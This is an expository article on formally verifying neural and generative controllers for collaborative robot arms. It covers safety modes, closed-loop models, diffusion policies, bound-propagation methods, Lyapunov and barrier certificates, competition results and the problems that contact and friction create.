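# Formal verification of learned adaptive controllers for collaborative robots, and where it falls short

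## The controllers, the robots and what counts as a guarantee

A collaborative robot, or cobot, is a robot arm designed to share a workspace with people, with or without physical contact. Most industrial arms work behind a fence, whereas a cobot hands over parts, steadies a workpiece or sorts objects on a table where someone is also working. *ISO/TS 15066 / ISO 10218-1 / ISO 10218-2*, ANSI's catalogue entry for the relevant safety standards, describes a space in which robot and human "can perform tasks concurrently during production operation".

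Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a stated property holds for every case in a stated set, under a stated model. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) traces its use from software to robot controllers with no learned parts, and then to neural networks, where verification has been much harder. A growing number of collaborative robots run on generative models, which are networks that draw samples resembling their training data. In November 2026, Yu, Liu and colleagues connected a vision-language model of 552 billion parameters to a network that generates motions for a two-armed robot, and the robot plugged in a charger in 9 of 10 trials (*ScaleVLA*, 2026). These trials are useful evidence of how well the robot does the task, but they don't prove that it won't injure the person beside it. Stating that guarantee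 precisely enough to prove it requires some control theory.

### Two ways of limiting harm

Under speed and separation monitoring (SSM), sensors track the distance between person and robot, and the robot slows and stops before any contact. Under power and force limiting (PFL), contact is allowed if its energy or force stays below a limit chosen to prevent pain and injury. IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company, lists a third type of collaboration in the current standard, hand-guided control, in which a person leads the arm directly. Only SSM and PFL matter for an arm moving on its own.

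Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, express both modes as a single condition: at every moment, either no collision is possible or the robot's kinetic energy T is at most a safe value T_safe. For PFL, T_safe is a pain or injury threshold that can depend on the body part, the sharpness of the robot's edge and whether the arm could clamp the person against something. For SSM, T_safe is zero, so the robot must already be standing still wherever a collision is possible, though a person may still walk into it. A collision counts as possible if the region the robot might occupy overlaps the region the person might occupy, given assumed limits on speed, acceleration, sensor delay and measurement error. The robot therefore also brakes in many cases where no collision would have happened.

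Kinetic energy is ½mv², so halving the speed cuts the energy to a quarter. This is why a PFL robot can keep working near a person when an SSM robot has to stop.

### The closed loop

The robot, its surroundings and its controller form a closed loop: each action changes what the controller sees next. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, use the standard equation for it, which in slightly simplified notation is

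x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k)).

The index k counts control steps. The state x(k) contains the joint angles and joint velocities and, for a cobot, the position and speed of the person's hands and body. The input u(k) is the command to the motors, for instance seven joint torques. The disturbance w(k) contains influences the designer neither chooses nor knows exactly, such as an unweighed payload, friction, a shove from a passer-by or the person's next movement. The function f describes the physics that determines the next state, x(k+1), from x(k), u(k) and w(k).

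The controller is a rule u(k) = π(x(k)). Substituting it into the equation gives the system that a verifier has to analyse, which is driven only by its starting state and its disturbances. Brunke and colleagues assume direct, possibly noisy, measurements of the state. A controller that works from camera images breaks this assumption, because the loop also contains the step from the scene to the pixels, which no short equation describes.

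### Impedance control

Many cobots do not track positions rigidly. Impedance control makes the arm behave like a spring and damper of chosen stiffness and damping. In one direction of motion the controller commands the force

F = K(p₀ − p) − Bv,

where p is the tool's position, v its velocity, p₀ the position it should have (the spring's rest point), K the stiffness in newtons per metre and B the damping. For a tool of effective mass m and a control period Δt, the closed loop becomes

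v(k+1) = v(k) + (Δt/m)(F(k) + w(k)),  p(k+1) = p(k) + Δt·v(k),

with w(k) as the push from outside.

Geiger, Asfour and colleagues set a baseline stiffness of 800 N/m on a KUKA arm in *Diffusion-Based Impedance Learning for Contact-Rich Manipulation Tasks* (2025). If someone holds the tool 1 cm from its rest point, the controller's virtual spring pushes back with 8 N. At 10 cm, it pushes with 80 N and stores 4 joules. High stiffness lets a robot press a part into place but can also jam the part or press hard on a hand. Low stiffness is gentler but may leave the task undone. Choosing the stiffness by hand is slow, which is one reason to have a network do it.

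### From Gaussian noise to an action chunk

A diffusion policy is a robot policy that produces actions with a diffusion or flow-matching model. It usually outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions generated together.

Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, train the diffusion version on human demonstrations. They add a random amount of Gaussian noise to a demonstrated chunk and train a network to predict the noise from the corrupted chunk and the camera images. At run time the procedure goes backwards. It starts from a chunk of pure noise and repeats

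A(j−1) = α(A(j) − γ·ε(O, A(j), j) + fresh noise),

where O is the latest observation, ε the network's estimate of the noise, and α and γ constants that depend on the step j. Each repetition costs one pass through the network. Chi and colleagues trained with 100 steps and, using a faster sampling scheme, ran the robot with 10, which took 0.1 seconds on a desktop graphics card.

Flow matching replaces the noise estimate with a velocity. Training draws a noise chunk ε and a demonstrated chunk A, places a point on the straight line between them, A_τ = (1−τ)ε + τA, and teaches the network the direction of travel, A − ε. At run time the sampler starts at τ = 0 with pure noise and takes small steps of size δ along the learned velocity v:

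A_(τ+δ) = A_τ + δ·v(A_τ, τ, O).

Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, take 10 such steps to produce 50 actions, which is one second of motion at their top rate of 50 actions per second. Yu and colleagues take four. (The π0 paper prints the training target with the opposite sign, ε − A, which does not fit its own sampling rule. *Two-Stage Post-Training for Flow-Based Embodied Foundation Models* (2026) has the two in agreement.)

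In a toy case, an action is a single number, −1 for passing an obstacle on the left and +1 for passing it on the right, and the demonstrators did each half of the time. The ideal velocity is then v = (tanh(τA_τ/(1−τ)²) − A_τ)/(1−τ). Four steps from a noise value of 0.40 give 0.30, 0.24, 0.35 and 1.00, so the robot passes on the right. By symmetry, it passes on the left from −0.40. The random draw picks the side, so the model can represent several good answers without averaging them, which is a main attraction of these models. But a start at 0.01 ends at 0.11, nearly straight ahead. With four steps, about 4% of Gaussian draws end between −0.5 and 0.5. More steps shrink that share but take more time, and a trained network still only approximates the ideal velocity.

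Sampling in several passes is still the norm. *DriftingVLA* (2026) presents a one-pass alternative, motivated by the cost of successive network evaluations.

Predicting actions in chunks keeps the robot's motion consistent. If the policy drew each action separately, it could pick left at one step and right at the next, and the arm would jitter. But chunks also make the robot slower to react. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the robot executes the first few actions of a chunk open-loop (without querying the policy again) and only then requests a new chunk. On one simulated benchmark, Yu and colleagues predict 16 actions and execute 8. On their real robot, each chunk took a median of 384 milliseconds to arrive, and a hand moving at one metre per second covers about 38 cm in that time.

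### Where the generative model enters

"A robot controlled by a diffusion model" can mean three quite different machines. All three use a generative prior, which is a generative model that serves as the controller's starting assumption about which motions, plans or stiffness values are sensible.

In most of the systems above, the model outputs the motion. Geiger and colleagues point out that such policies typically run on top of a position controller with fixed gains, so nothing explicitly controls the arm's stiffness. The force on a person then depends on the gap between the commanded and actual positions. If the network places its target 10 cm beyond someone's forearm and the stiffness is 800 N/m, the arm presses on the forearm with 80 N, even if the motion looked sensible in the training data.

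A generative model can instead determine the stiffness. In Geiger and colleagues' system, the planned motion stays fixed and the diffusion model never outputs a motor command. From the measured position and contact force, the model reconstructs where the spring's rest point would have to be to be consistent with that contact. Let e be the displacement from this point and F the external force. The controller equates the spring energy ½k‖e‖² with the work F·e, which gives k = 2(F·e)/‖e‖², and subtracts k from the baseline stiffness. A force of 5 N along a displacement of 2 cm gives k = 500 N/m, so the stiffness drops from 800 to 300 N/m. The full method adds a damping term and treats directions differently according to their relevance to the task. It also clips the stiffness between zero and the baseline, so no network output can make the spring stiffer than the engineer allowed. This bound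 holds without any analysis of the network, but it doesn't establish that changing the stiffness during contact is safe. That depends on passivity, the property that a system cannot give out more energy than it has stored or received. In the Adaptive Compliance Policy, which Geiger and colleagues describe as related to their method, the network directly predicts compliance-related quantities, along with a virtual target that the robot tracks.

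The remaining place for a generative model is inside a planner, where it proposes candidate plans to a sampling optimiser such as MPPI (model predictive path integral control, which simulates many random control sequences and averages them, weighting cheaper ones more). Honda (2025), in *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference*, writes the distribution that the optimiser aims for as

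π(plan) ∝ exp(−J(plan)/λ) · p(plan),

where J is the plan's cost, including penalties for coming near a person, λ sets how strongly cost counts, and p is the prior. A Gaussian around the previous solution is the usual prior, and some researchers have put a diffusion model trained on demonstrations in its place. The cost term can demote a dangerous proposal, which looks like a safeguard. It works only on the plans that the prior actually supplies, though, and Honda warns that an overly narrow prior can miss the best solution altogether. If none of the sampled plans is safe, reweighting them does not produce a safe one by design.

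These differences determine what a verifier must examine. If the model outputs motion, the arm can receive any output the network can produce. In Geiger and colleagues' design, the network's output sets only the stiffness, within fixed bounds. In a planner, the verifier must examine the network, the cost function and the averaging together.

### Two meanings of "adaptive"

Roboticists use "adaptive" for a fixed network that reacts to measured forces, and also for a controller whose parameters change during use. Geiger and colleagues' system is adaptive in the first sense, because the stiffness changes many times a second but the network's weights do not change after training. Control engineers usually use the word in the second sense. Brunke and colleagues describe adaptive control as adjusting controller parameters online to suit an uncertain system, and contrast it with robust control,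 which finds a single fixed controller for all disturbances within a known bound.

The closed-loop equation shows why the distinction matters. A reactive controller is a fixed rule π, so one proof can cover it for as long as nobody retrains it. A controller with changing parameters θ needs a further equation,

θ(k+1) = g(θ(k), x(k), u(k)),

and the proof must cover every value that θ can reach. Brunke and colleagues add that the parameters do not in general converge to the true ones, so a verifier cannot simply assume that learning ends in the right place.

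Even a controller with a fixed network often has memory. Geiger and colleagues estimate stiffness over a sliding window of 16 measurements (80 milliseconds), and a policy that outputs actions in chunks has a queue of actions not yet executed. The window and the queue both belong in the state x, since two arms in the same pose with different queues will move differently. The Gaussian noise from which a diffusion policy starts belongs in w.

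### The form of a claim, and its strength

A verification claim about a cobot has the form "for all starting states in a set X and all disturbances in a set W, the state stays in a safe set S". S might contain every state in which the robot is either clear of the person or below the energy limit. Manganaris and colleagues describe formal languages for such requirements, with operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". Staying in S is an "always" requirement. For a system with finitely many states, model checking explores every possible execution and either confirms that the requirement holds or returns a counterexample. A robot arm has a continuum of states, so the verifier has to work with whole sets of them at once.

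A very small example shows such a proof. Let x be the tool's deviation from its planned path in centimetres, and suppose that each control step halves the deviation while outside pushes add at most 1 cm:

x(k+1) = 0.5·x(k) + w(k),  |w(k)| ≤ 1.

Let X be all deviations up to 2 cm and S all deviations up to 5 cm. If |x(k)| ≤ 2, then |x(k+1)| ≤ 0.5·2 + 1 = 2. By induction, a tool that starts in X never deviates by more than 2 cm, so it never leaves S. No experiment could establish this, because there are infinitely many starting points and push sequences. But if real pushes reach 3 cm per step, the deviation can climb towards 6 cm and leave S. The proof is still correct, but it applies only when pushes are at most 1 cm per step.

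Claims about real systems come in three strengths:

| Strength | Typical statement | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | The state stays in S for all of X and W | Every case in the model |
| Probability with confidence | With 95% confidence, at least 99% of runs stay in S | New runs drawn under the same conditions as the sampled ones |
| Observed rate | 9 of 10 trials succeeded | Those ten trials |

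Brunke and colleagues use a related scale with three safety levels: constraints that always hold, constraints that hold with probability p, and constraints that the design only encourages, for instance through a penalty in the cost function. Their scale grades what a designer requires of the controller, whereas the table grades what someone has shown about it. A designer may require p = 0.999 but have only a few dozen trials as evidence. People also tend to quote only one of the two numbers in the probabilistic claim. The 99% refers to future runs, and the 95% accounts for the risk that the sampled runs were unrepresentative by chance.

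An observed success rate may not hold under other conditions. On two suites of simulated tabletop tasks, Yu and colleagues' policy succeeded in 96.8% and 98.6% of trials. With changed objects and surroundings, and no retraining, the average fell to 45.1%. These rates also measure only task success. If a robot hit someone's wrist while plugging in the charger, the trial would still count as a success unless the experimenters recorded contact separately.

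### What every proof depends on

Proofs are the strongest of these claims and also the easiest to read too much into. Brunke and colleagues point out that safety guarantees can only come from the assumptions and structure in the formal statement of the problem. For a cobot, there are four places to look for these.

The model, which consists of f, X and W, comes first. Römer and colleagues prove that their safety filter keeps a diffusion policy within SSM or PFL limits. They explicitly assume that the arm follows its planned trajectory with bounded error, that the sensors locate people with bounded error and delay, and that people do not exceed given speeds and accelerations. These assumptions are reasonable, and each can be checked on a real installation, but they do not cover a person whom the sensors miss entirely.

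The specification also has to express what people care about. "Kinetic energy below the threshold at contact" is precise, but it doesn't cover a hot workpiece or a part that slips from the gripper. The proof also takes the threshold as given, so if the threshold is wrong for a particular hand or tool edge, a robot that provably meets the specification can still injure someone.

The proof must also cover the controller as deployed. Chi and colleagues use 100 denoising steps in training and 10 on the robot, which is ordinary engineering, but a theorem about the 100-step sampler would not carry over to the 10-step one. The proof must also match the number of actions executed per chunk, the delay before a chunk arrives, the rounding of the network's arithmetic and the low-level controller underneath. Fine-tuning the policy on new demonstrations produces a new π, to which the old proof no longer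 applies.

Finally, the checker must be sound, meaning that whenever it reports "safe", the property holds in the model. Tools for continuous systems achieve this by over-approximation: they compute a set that contains the true reachable set (all states that the system can get to from X under W) and is usually larger, so their errors are false alarms. A programming mistake or careless rounding can omit some reachable states and silently invalidate the guarantee. Falsification, which Manganaris and colleagues place among the weaker methods, searches for a single violating run. It is good at finding bugs, and one violation disproves the property, but even a million simulated runs without a violation leave the rest of X and W unexamined.

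## Proving properties of a fixed neural controller

Once its weights are fixed after training, a neural controller is an ordinary function π, built from additions, multiplications and a simple non-linear step. The most common non-linear step is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. There are two main ways to prove that a robot with such a controller stays safe. One is to propagate a set of states through the controller and the physics, step by step, and check that the set never touches an unsafe state. The other is to find a function of the state, often an energy, whose behaviour over a single step rules out unsafe states for all time. Both methods need bounds on a network's output over a region of inputs, and computing those bounds is most of the difficulty.

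### Interval bounds

Take the tool from the earlier induction proof again, this time without outside pushes. The command u shifts it directly, so that its deviation x, in centimetres, becomes x⁺ = x + u. The controller that halves the deviation is u = −0.5x. As a ReLU network it has two neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x),  h₂ = ReLU(−x),  u = −0.5h₁ + 0.5h₂.

Only h₁ is above zero when x is positive, and only h₂ when x is negative. In both cases u = −0.5x, so the closed loop is x⁺ = 0.5x. If x starts anywhere in [−1, 1], the true reachable set after one step is [−0.5, 0.5], and it halves in width at every later step.

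Interval bound propagation replaces each number in the computation with its lowest and highest possible value. Here h₁ and h₂ both lie in [0, 1], so u lies in [−0.5, 0.5], which is its exact range. The error comes in the final addition, where interval arithmetic adds the largest x to the largest u and gets x⁺ in [−1.5, 1.5]. No real state reaches these limits, because x = 1 always comes with u = −0.5, but the two ranges don't record that link. From [−1.5, 1.5] the next step gives [−2.25, 2.25], and after ten steps the bound is about ±58 cm, while the true deviation is below a thousandth of a centimetre. The result is a valid over-approximation, but it is useless because it would raise a false alarm for almost any safety limit.

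### Linear bounds and the choice of slope

Tools of the CROWN family, named after an early algorithm of this kind, keep the link by bounding each neuron between two straight lines in the input. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, state the general guarantee. For a network G and a box of inputs z, the tool returns matrices A and C and vectors b and d such that

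Az + b ≤ G(z) ≤ Cz + d

for every z in the box. The same holds for any chain of supported operations, so G can include the robot's physics as well as its controller.

For a ReLU whose input z ranges over [−1, 1], the best upper line joins the two end points and is (z + 1)/2. Below the ReLU there is a choice. Any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 stays underneath it. In the example this gives

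αx ≤ h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2,  −αx ≤ h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2.

An upper bound on x⁺ = x − 0.5h₁ + 0.5h₂ needs the lower line for h₁, which has a negative weight, and the upper line for h₂:

x⁺ ≤ x − 0.5αx + 0.25(1 − x) = (0.75 − 0.5α)x + 0.25.

The right-hand side is largest at x = 1, where it equals 1 − 0.5α. By symmetry the lower bound is −(1 − 0.5α). Everything now depends on α:

| Method | After one step | After ten steps |
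|---|---|---|
| Intervals | ±1.5 | ±58 |
| Linear bounds, α = 0 | ±1 | ±1 |
| Linear bounds, α = 0.5 | ±0.75 | ±0.056 |
| Linear bounds, α = 1 | ±0.5 (exact) | ±0.001 (exact) |

With α = 0, the bound is loose but still proves that the tool never deviates from its path by more than 1 cm. It isn't tight enough to prove that the tool returns to the path, since the tightness needed depends on the property.

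Slope optimisation, known as α-CROWN, adjusts α by gradient steps to tighten the bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so stopping early may leave the bound looser but still correct. In a real network, each neuron whose input can change sign has its own slopes, and a slope that tightens the bound on one motor command may loosen the bound on another.

### Splitting

Splitting the input range at zero removes the problem in the example. On [0, 1], h₁ equals x and h₂ equals 0, so both neurons are linear and the linear bounds give the exact output range, [0, 0.5]. On the left half, they give [−0.5, 0]. A neuron is stable if its input keeps one sign over the whole region, and only unstable neurons loosen the bounds.

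Splitting helps plain intervals too. With an even number n of equal pieces, the interval bound in the example is ±(0.5 + 1/n), so 20 pieces give ±0.55. This takes little computation for one variable, but a seven-joint arm has seven angles and seven velocities, and splitting each into 20 pieces makes about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ boxes, not counting the position of a person.

The alternative is to split on neurons, assuming in one case that a given ReLU is active and in the other that it is inactive. With N unstable neurons there are up to 2^N cases. Branch-and-bound reduces this number by computing bounds for each case and splitting only the cases that the bounds don't settle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes how the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, does this. It computes linear bounds on a graphics card, optimises the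 slopes, and then branches, using each assumption about a neuron when it recomputes the bounds. For smaller networks it can pass the problem to a mixed-integer programming solver, which treats "active or inactive" as a yes-or-no variable.

The difficulty of verification depends on how the network is written as well as on the function it computes. A single linear unit could compute u = −0.5x without a ReLU, and even the simplest linear bound would then be exact. Relusplitter, one of the competition's benchmarks, makes verification harder by rewriting a network into an equivalent one with more unstable neurons.

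### Many steps

Over several steps, a further loss of precision appears that does not occur in a one-dimensional example. In suitable units, a mass on an undamped spring traces a circle when its position is plotted against its velocity. Suppose the state starts somewhere in the square from −1 to 1 on both axes and turns by 45° per control step. After one step, the square stands on a corner and reaches √2, about 1.41, along each axis. A tool that stores only an upright box around this shape therefore has a box of ±1.41. One step later its box is ±2, although the true set has turned by 90° in total and is the original square again. After 20 steps, the box is ±1,024, while the true set is still within ±1.41. This error comes entirely from redrawing the box at each step, as the example contains no network.

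Nath and colleagues describe the usual fix: chain N steps into one computation and bound the result once. In the spring example, two chained steps make an exact quarter turn, so the bound loses no precision. If N covers the whole time horizon, the method is called one-shot reachability. The drawback is a larger computation, because the chain contains N copies of the controller and of the physics.

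Tools can also store shapes that fit more tightly than boxes. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four programs that verify closed loops with neural controllers. JuliaReach passes zonotopes through the network. A zonotope is a sum of line segments, so it can be tilted and would represent the rotated square exactly. CORA uses a curved variant, polynomial zonotopes. CROWN-Reach combines CROWN's linear bounds for the network with Taylor models for the physics. A Taylor model describes the current state as a polynomial in the starting state plus a small error interval.

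All these computations cover a fixed number of steps. They extend to unlimited time if the reachable set after one step lies inside the starting set, as [−0.5, 0.5] lies inside [−1, 1]. By induction, the state can never leave the starting set. For most robots, the starting set does not have this property, and someone has to find a set that does.

### Lyapunov and barrier functions

A Lyapunov function V provides such sets. It assigns a number to each state, like the energy of a ball in a bowl, and for a loop x⁺ = f(x, π(x)) that should settle at x = 0 it must satisfy three conditions in a region around zero:

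- V(0) = 0,
- V(x) > 0 for every other x in the region,
- V(x⁺) < V(x) for every other x in the region.

If V, f and π are continuous and the set of states with V(x) ≤ c lies inside the region, then every motion that starts in this set stays in it and converges to zero. For the two-neuron controller, V(x) = |x| works, because |x⁺| = 0.5|x|. Brunke and colleagues distinguish plain stability, in which the system stays close to the desired state, from asymptotic stability, in which it converges to that state. The strict inequality in the third condition gives asymptotic stability, the stronger property.

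Safety often needs less than convergence. A barrier function B must satisfy

- B(x) ≥ 0 for every starting state,
- B(x) < 0 for every unsafe state,
- B(x⁺) ≥ (1 − γ)B(x) for every state with B(x) ≥ 0 and every disturbance in W, with a fixed γ between 0 and 1.

Since B starts at zero or above and the last condition keeps it there, the system never reaches an unsafe state. In continuous time, the last condition becomes dB/dt ≥ −κB for a positive constant κ. When outside pushes of up to 1 cm are included again, B(x) = 2 − |x| is a barrier function for the tool. Because |x⁺| ≤ 0.5|x| + 1, we have B(x⁺) ≥ 1 − 0.5|x| = 0.5·B(x), so γ = 0.5 works and gives the same 2 cm limit as the induction proof. Engineers also use barrier functions to correct unsafe commands while the robot is running, but here the function serves only as a proof.

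For a robot arm with a neural controller nobody can usually write V or B down by hand, so researchers train a second network to play the part. A network verifier can then check it. Chaining the controller, the physics and V gives one large network,

D(x) = V(f(x, π(x))) − V(x),

and the verifier has to show that D is negative throughout the region. This is the great attraction of the approach: a question about unlimited time becomes a question about a single pass through a bigger network, to which linear bounds and branch-and-bound apply directly. (The competition's standard file format could not express a property that uses the same network twice, as V(x⁺) and V(x) do, until a new version came out in 2026. Before that, people had to build everything into one network by hand.)

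The check always fails at x = 0, because D is exactly zero there and any over-approximation on a box around that point will allow slightly positive values. In practice, the check therefore leaves out a small neighbourhood of zero. In the two-neuron example, V falls by at least 0.05 per step wherever 0.1 < |x| < 1, so from any start in this range the tool comes within 0.1 cm of its path in at most 18 steps, though it actually takes four. A separate check must show that the tool then stays within that distance.

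### Training against counterexamples

When the verifier finds a state at which a condition fails, that state is added to the training data. Consider a controller that overshoots, with closed loop x⁺ = −0.8x, and a candidate function V(x) = ReLU(x) + a·ReLU(−x) with a = 0.5. V must decrease at each step, but from x = −1 to the next state, 0.8, it rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Training on this counterexample increases a. At a = 0.9, V falls from 0.9 to 0.8 when x = −1, and from 1 to 0.72 when x = 1. Because V and the next state both scale with the size of x, V now decreases from every nonzero x, and the verifier finds no further violation. The same is true for any a between 0.8 and 1.25.

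With real networks, the procedure also alternates between training and verification, often adjusting the controller along with V. It is not guaranteed to end, and if it doesn't, the designer cannot tell whether the control loop is unstable, the network for V is too small, or the verifier's bounds are too loose.

The published examples are small. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes a benchmark based on a quadrotor (a four-rotor drone) moving in a vertical plane. The system has six state variables, and the network to be checked has 275 parameters. The region consists of rings c₁ < V(x) < c₂ with randomly chosen limits, which also exclude the troublesome origin. The α,β-CROWN team, who supplied the benchmark, reported that year that a new technique for discarding solved parts of the region had cut the running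 time of such Lyapunov proofs by more than half. The competition's cersyve benchmark covers learned certificates with two to six inputs and 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

The quadrotor benchmark also simplifies the dynamics. Its f is a shallow ReLU network trained to approximate the quadrotor's equations, so that the verifier doesn't have to handle sines and cosines. A proof therefore applies only to this approximation. Extending it to the equations requires bounding the approximation error, enlarging the disturbance set W to include that error, and proving the property again.

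### How hard the problem is in general

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether any input to a network with rational weights satisfies a given set of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. If the constraints describe a safety violation, any such input is a counterexample, and showing that none exists proves that the violation cannot occur. All known algorithms for NP-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case.

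One of the competition's benchmarks shows why verifying even a small network can be very hard. The benchmark, described by Kaulen and colleagues, encodes 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. The example clause can be encoded as the neuron ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃), which outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. An output y₁, equal to 1 minus the sum of these neurons, reaches 1 only if every clause holds. Two more neurons per variable compute the smaller of x and 1 − x, which is zero only if x is exactly 0 or 1, and a second output y₂ adds these values up. Checking whether any input gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 is therefore the same as checking whether the 3-SAT problem has a solution. A problem with 100 variables and 500 clauses needs only 700 hidden neurons.

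The worst-case difficulty of verification is a poor guide to how hard a particular trained network is to verify, because trained networks are not designed to be hard to verify. The first verification runs on ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each, took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2025 verification competition allowed 116 seconds per property.

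Verifying closed loops over unlimited time is harder still and, in general, undecidable. Siegelmann and Sontag showed in the 1990s that a recurrent network with rational weights, one that feeds its output back in as its next input, can simulate any computer program. Their neurons clip values to between 0 and 1, which two ReLUs can do by computing ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1). If the physics is as simple as x⁺ = x + u and the controller computes u = N(x) − x for such a network N, the closed loop is x⁺ = N(x), which is the recurrent network itself. An algorithm that could always decide whether a neural control loop ever enters an unsafe set could therefore decide whether any given program ever halts, which Turing proved no algorithm can do.

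No tool can decide safety for every control loop in exact arithmetic. A particular loop can still be proved safe by finding a Lyapunov or barrier function. For a fixed number of steps with linear physics, the question is decidable because unrolling the loop yields one larger ReLU network.

### What verifiers handle today

The network sizes quoted for neural network verification mostly refer to checks of a single pass through the network. Ladner and colleagues list 3,618 tasks in the 2026 competition, on networks with between a few hundred and 138 million parameters. The largest is VGG-16, an image classifier, and its tasks ask for a proof that its answer stays the same when someone alters between one pixel and all 150,528 colour values of a picture. The organisers set these tasks, and tools did not necessarily solve them; a tool that ran out of time on one scored zero. The selection of tasks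 for two other image classifiers, with 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters, is better evidence of what works. The benchmark's designers first removed every picture for which plain CROWN, with no branching, already gave a proof. Proofs therefore exist for networks with millions of parameters, but they concern tiny changes to one picture, and CROWN had already been used in training these networks.

A controller needs a proof over a much larger region, covering all the states it may start from, and the errors of each step feed into the next. Sasaki and colleagues report on 12 closed-loop benchmarks, whose controllers have at most 1,000 neurons in at most five hidden layers. Nath and colleagues put the practical limit at a few hundred neurons, which is why they verify a small tracking controller instead of a generative planner with millions. Some of the 2026 results:

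| System | State variables | Controller's hidden layers | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 3 × 20 neurons | 5 s | All four tools prove it, in 0.04 to 7 s |
| Mobile robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s | Two tools, in 135 and 412 s |
| The same robot, trained for verification | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s | All four tools, in 2 to 33 s |
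| Quadrotor reaching a set height | 12 | 3 × 64 | 5 s | Two tools, in 33 s and 58 min |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 s | No proof |

The most encouraging result is for the mobile robot. Its designers trained two controllers with the same architecture, one in the usual way and one on whole sets of uncertain states. CORA took 412 seconds on the ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds on the set-trained one. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 640 pieces for the ordinary controller and 25 for the set-trained one. Designers can evidently make a controller much easier to verify if they plan for it from the start.

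For the quadrotor, whether a proof succeeded depended on the tool and the size of the starting set. The quadrotor starts anywhere within ±0.4 in three position and three velocity variables. CROWN-Reach proved the property by splitting this set into 1,024 pieces, which took almost an hour. JuliaReach could not prove the property for the full set, although simulations suggested that it holds. JuliaReach succeeded only for a starting set of ±0.004, which has a hundredth of the width in each of the six dimensions and a trillionth of the volume.

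Long sequences of short steps are another obstacle. A benchmark in which a cart balances a pole runs for 10 seconds with a control step of 0.02 seconds, which requires 500 passes through the network. CORA verified it only after the starting set was shrunk to 40% of its width in each dimension. The docking benchmark has linear physics and a shallow network, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to its non-linear safety condition, a speed limit that depends on distance. That condition may not be the only cause, because CORA's reachable set also grew explosively over the 40 seconds while the simulated runs looked stable.

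The benchmark most like a robot arm is the double pendulum, which has two links and a motor torque at each joint. JuliaReach needed 14 minutes to prove that one of its controllers stays within bounds for one second, CROWN-Reach needed 67 seconds, and CORA neither proved nor disproved this. Another controller, labelled "more robust", broke the tighter limits its designers had set for it. A cobot typically has six or seven joints, and the impedance controller of Geiger and colleagues takes a measurement every 5 milliseconds, so ten seconds of work means 2,000 steps. Progress towards such systems is slow. Between 2025 and 2026, the solved and unsolved cases hardly changed, and the main improvement was that JuliaReach became two to four times faster on several benchmarks.

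A "holds" verdict from a competition tool is not always a proof. For large networks, NNV can switch to a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, and SobolBox's developer calls its positive verdicts "high-confidence but unsound" because they rest on sampling. Even tools that aim for proofs can have bugs. The organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer, against 10 awarded for a right one, and include a benchmark whose tasks all have hidden counterexamples, so any "holds" verdict on it is wrong. Vibecheck, which placed second in 2026, came out of two months of work with an AI coding assistant. For a robot that works next to people, an independent check of the verifier's output would be desirable, whether a person or an AI wrote the verifier's code.

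### Contact and friction

Seemingly minor choices in the model f can reverse a verification result. In the single-pendulum benchmark, the controller updates its torque every 0.05 seconds and holds it constant between updates. Three tools proved that the pendulum reaches its safe range in time. The fourth, immrax, can only handle a controller that updates continuously, and under this assumption it found a starting state from which the same network fails to bring the pendulum into the range in time.

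Contact is a much bigger step. In free space, the force on a tool comes from its controller. When the tool touches a table or a hand, another force appears at once. A simple model is

F_contact = −k_c · ReLU(p),

where p is how far the tool has pressed into the surface and k_c is the stiffness of the surface. Conveniently, this is just another ReLU, so a network verifier can represent it. The trouble is its slope. Suppose that k_c is 50,000 N/m and the controller's own stiffness is 800 N/m. An uncertainty of 1 mm in the tool's position then corresponds to 0.8 N in free space and 50 N in contact. If the verifier knows only that p lies within ±1 mm, the upper line over this ReLU allows 25 N at p = 0, where the true force is zero. This error enters the velocity, then the next position, and the reachable set swells just when the robot touches someone.

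Contact force can also build up between measurements. With an effective mass of 2 kg and a speed of 0.25 m/s, the force on the same surface reaches about 56 N within 5 milliseconds and peaks at 79 N after 10. A controller that measures every 5 milliseconds may not detect the contact until the force has reached most of its peak. A proof that covers only the sampling instants can also miss the peak, which is the value a force limit restricts.

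Some models treat both bodies as rigid, so contact takes no time and the velocity jumps, for instance from v to −0.3v. If the uncertainty about the tool's height spans the edge of a table, the tool hits the edge in some states of the reachable set and passes over it in others, and the set splits into two pieces that move apart. Each further possible contact can split these pieces again. Verification researchers call a system that combines continuous motion with such sudden changes a hybrid system. None of the 12 benchmarks involves bodies that collide. Only one, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, has switching controllers, and even that one required special code in both CORA and JuliaReach, which have no built-in support for such controllers.

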